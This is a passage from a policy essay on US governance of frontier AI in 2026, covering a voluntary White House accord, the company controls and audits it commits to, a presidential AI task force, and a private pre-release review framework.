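Even a friendly administration could not easily provide a full antitrust waiver by itself, because subscribers can still sue if federal officials decline to. Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act give competitors some protection, and officials could try to use one for AI safety. But President Trump showed little interest in a slowdown. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes him as calling the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX".

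### The White House accord

Instead, Trump invited the companies to lunch. On 29 September, four days after the appeals court had upheld Anthropic's exclusion from defence contracts, Amodei and Trump signed the same one-page document at the White House. The heads of Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it too, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Trump calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term he has told federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, which quotes most of the text, gives its formal title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company promised four layers of checks:

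- internal controls that monitor what its models can do during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop them from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work and fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the others and sees that the company acts on them.

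The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

The accord leaves every company in charge of its own models. Each company's auditors report to its board, not to the government or rivals, and there is no penalty for breaking a promise. CBS News reported that Trump called the standards "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". According to the text, it may make sense to turn the commitments into law "over time". President Biden obtained similar voluntary promises from AI companies in 2023.

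At first the accord had no dates. On 3 December administration officials met the six companies and set some, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By the end of January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance. These dates make the accord more useful than a general statement of good intentions, because anyone can check in January whether a company has named an auditor, though it will be much harder to check whether the auditor saw anything important.

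### The task force and the unpublished framework

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then to report on how the government should handle AI, so its report is due in mid-February 2027. It has asked the president's council of science advisers to study three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and the control of AI models (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

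The task force will also consider whether the law should require AI developers to report security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their safeguards to the government, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. It has no announced role in enforcing the accord. Two Democrats in Congress, Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer, doubted that it would lead to lasting protections.

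Its membership shows how easily the state's different roles can mix. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. One vice chair is the chief technology officer of the Pentagon, a major customer that is fighting one of the developers in court, and Hegseth is also a member. Another vice chair runs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law. If the government bought shares in the companies, the group could include all four of the roles that worry Kalash.

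In June 2026 Trump ordered a separate, voluntary system for reviewing frontier models before their release. Officials discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House in August but kept the rules private, and smaller developers complained (Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). In September a coalition asked the administration to publish the framework so that Congress could use it in writing a law (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). Secrecy may be reasonable for test details if developers could use them to train their models to pass. It is much harder to justify for the rules, because a small developer cannot follow rules it has not seen, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat companies equally.

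Most binding safety rules for frontier developers come from US states. Crowell & Moring cite state laws that require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and an Illinois law that requires safety audits. Congress is still considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill with similar aims. Reporting was one of the mildest measures on Cheng and Katzke's list, but the federal government has so far been more willing to blacklist a developer than to require all developers to report.
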